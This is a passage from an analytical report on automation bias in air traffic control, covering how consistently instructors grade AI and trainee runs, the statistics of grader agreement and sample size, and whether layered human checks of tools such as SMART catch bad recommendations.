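Carvell and colleagues also checked whether different instructors would grade the same run similarly. They replayed 19 runs by human trainees and AI systems, and at least seven instructors independently scored each one. The average correlation between two instructors' scores (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, where 1 means they ranked the runs identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64.

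These are close to being the same result in two forms. With seven instructors who all rank the same runs, the average correlation follows from W:

average rho = (7 × W − 1) ÷ (7 − 1) = (7 × 0.64 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.58

The formula also gives a W of about 0.14, not zero, for random scoring. Carvell and colleagues shuffled the instructors' scores and confirmed that the agreement was far above chance. They call it strong, but with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors could easily disagree about a particular run.

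A panel is much more dependable than a single expert. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how reliable an average is, gives

reliability of seven instructors' average = (7 × 0.59) ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.59) ≈ 0.91

For three instructors, the figure is 0.81. So an airport that wanted to find wrong landing orders in its records should probably ask several controllers about each order, at least when the error isn't obvious. If it asked only the supervisor on duty, it would mislabel some good orders as bad, and the controllers who followed them would look biased.

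The instructors scored the AI systems as consistently as they scored the trainees. That is encouraging, but they could also agree because they share the same habits. Hawk scored better than Falcon for controlling, which Carvell and colleagues attribute to its solutions looking more like the techniques instructors teach. Falcon tended to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones. Its lower score may partly reflect real weaknesses, since repeatable methods are easier to supervise, and partly the same preference for familiar solutions that Westin studied in controllers.

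The tests don't show whether anyone would have followed the systems' bad decisions. The instructors were watching for mistakes, had no traffic of their own, and didn't have to approve anything. But researchers could use the same method for the first half of an experiment on overrides. A panel would grade a set of recommended landing orders, and other controllers would then receive those orders as advice during busy traffic. Researchers could see whether the controllers rejected the orders that the panel had marked down, or only those that looked unfamiliar.

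### From the laboratory to the operations room

Licensed controllers know far more than the students in many of the experiments. In the FAA's test of conflict advice, they rejected wrong altitudes that broke a rule they knew by heart. The managers who receive SMART's advice should also know which routes through their airspace get congested in bad weather. But they have had little time to learn when SMART's forecasts go wrong, and knowing the traffic well doesn't teach them that.

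Controllers also have fewer recommendations to reject than most study participants did. Carvell and colleagues write that today's tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts without suggesting what to do. This seems true for many of a controller's decisions, but arrival managers do recommend a landing sequence and sometimes a speed.

Sequencing tools probably fail much less often at work than in experiments. Strickland's aid was wrong in one of every ten decisions, and three of the four recommendations in Delft's faulty scenarios were wrong. If people check less as errors become rarer, laboratory results could underestimate how often controllers miss an error when one occurs.

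Because wrong orders are rare, the question is hard to answer from operational data too. A researcher needs about 96 wrong orders to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, what share of them controllers follow. If the tool makes one such error in 500 recommendations, the researcher has to collect around 48,000 recommendations and find the wrong ones. Planting errors in a simulator takes far less work, but it also changes the error rate that people experience.

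SMART puts more people between the software and the aircraft than any of the experiments did. Suppose the Washington specialists, the command center and the local manager would each catch half of all bad recommendations. If they check independently, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% get through. If the second and third don't check because they assume the first already has, 50% get through. Skitka's students handled wrong instructions no better with a partner than alone, so it would be unwise to assume that the three offices check independently.

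Controllers and managers can also have more time to react than participants in the Strickland, MUFASA and Delft experiments, who had at most 30 seconds for each decision. A controller can work on a landing order for several minutes, and a manager may hear about a reroute well before the flight leaves. The extra time helps only if there is something to check the advice against. The controller can see whether B or C is closer, but a manager who doubts a forecast may have only other forecasts to compare it with. Waiting would bring better evidence, but the flight may have left the gate by then.
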